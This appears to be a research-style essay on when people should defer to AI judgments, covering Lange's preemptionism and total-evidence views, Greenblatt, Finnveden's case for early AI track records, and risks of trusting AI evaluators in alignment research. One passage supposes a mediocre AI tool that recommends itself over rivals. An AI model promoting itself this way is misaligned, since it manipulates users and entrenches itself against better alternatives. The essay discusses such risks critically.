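Philosophers disagree about what a person should do with her own reasons once she knows an authority's judgment. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies this debate to AI. On the view Lange calls *AI preemptionism*, someone who recognises that an AI is more reliable than she is in some field should replace her reasons with its verdict. The main argument for this view is that if the AI has a better track record than she does, adjusting its answers to fit her own opinions will tend to make those answers worse.

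Lange prefers a *total evidence* view, on which a person treats the AI's verdict as a strong reason and weighs it together with her other reasons. An AI can miss something she knows. If she drops her own reasons and the AI gives none that she can follow, she can't explain or defend her conclusion. Lange adds that AIs show fewer signs of error, such as hesitation, than human experts do, so people may come to think AIs are infallible.

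In practice the two views are closer than they sound, because Lange also thinks people should normally defer to an AI of proven reliability. Lange thinks they should hold back or reconsider if they have reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider, if the question lies outside the field in which the AI has proved reliable, if there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, or if an equally reliable person or AI disagrees.

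The radiologists who weighed AI predictions for chest X-rays together with their own evidence became no more accurate on average, which gives preemptionists some support. Lange's view describes how an ideal reasoner would treat a verdict, but real people may do better with a cruder rule when the AI has a good record on that exact question.

Much of alignment research lacks such a record, so under Lange's first condition people should usually not defer to AI evaluators there. A preemptionist could agree, since the argument for preemption also depends on the AI having proved more reliable in the field. The condition about disagreement offers less protection, because AIs with similar training may all make the same mistake and so never disagree.

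Lange asks what a person should believe, while Greenblatt asks what she should do. A person with a week to act might think the AI's plan has a 40% chance of working and her own has a 20% chance. She can then follow the AI's plan while believing it will probably fail. She would still have a reason to look for further evidence and to change course if the evidence warranted it.

### Early records and later trust

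People may decide which AI methods they trust before they use those methods on the hardest questions. Finnveden argues that AIs should start building track records on important real-world questions early, so that people can later judge them by those records. He also thinks people may be more willing to support a new method of finding the truth before they know its conclusions, because they have a motive to oppose it once they learn that it contradicts them. For example, a government could agree on how to test AI policy advisers before it sees any of their advice.

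Finnveden calls the case for such lasting effects "less solid" than the case that AI will matter for what people believe. One reason for doubt is that human forecasters have kept careful records for years, but most institutions have not adopted their methods. He suspects that AI forecasting will spread more easily because people already expect AI performance to be measured in numbers.

People can also come to trust the wrong system early on. Forethought warns that a mediocre tool that gains users first could be hard to displace, particularly if it recommends itself over its rivals. Forethought suggests open systems that outsiders can audit, but does not advise waiting, since some tool will come first anyway.

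A good early record could make this problem worse if people then trust the AI on questions the record doesn't cover. Forecasting is among the easiest skills to score, so AIs will probably earn reputations for it before anyone can score their judgment of safety arguments. A government that had relied on an AI's forecasts for several years might then accept its view that a new system was safe, although none of those forecasts had tested its ability to judge safety.
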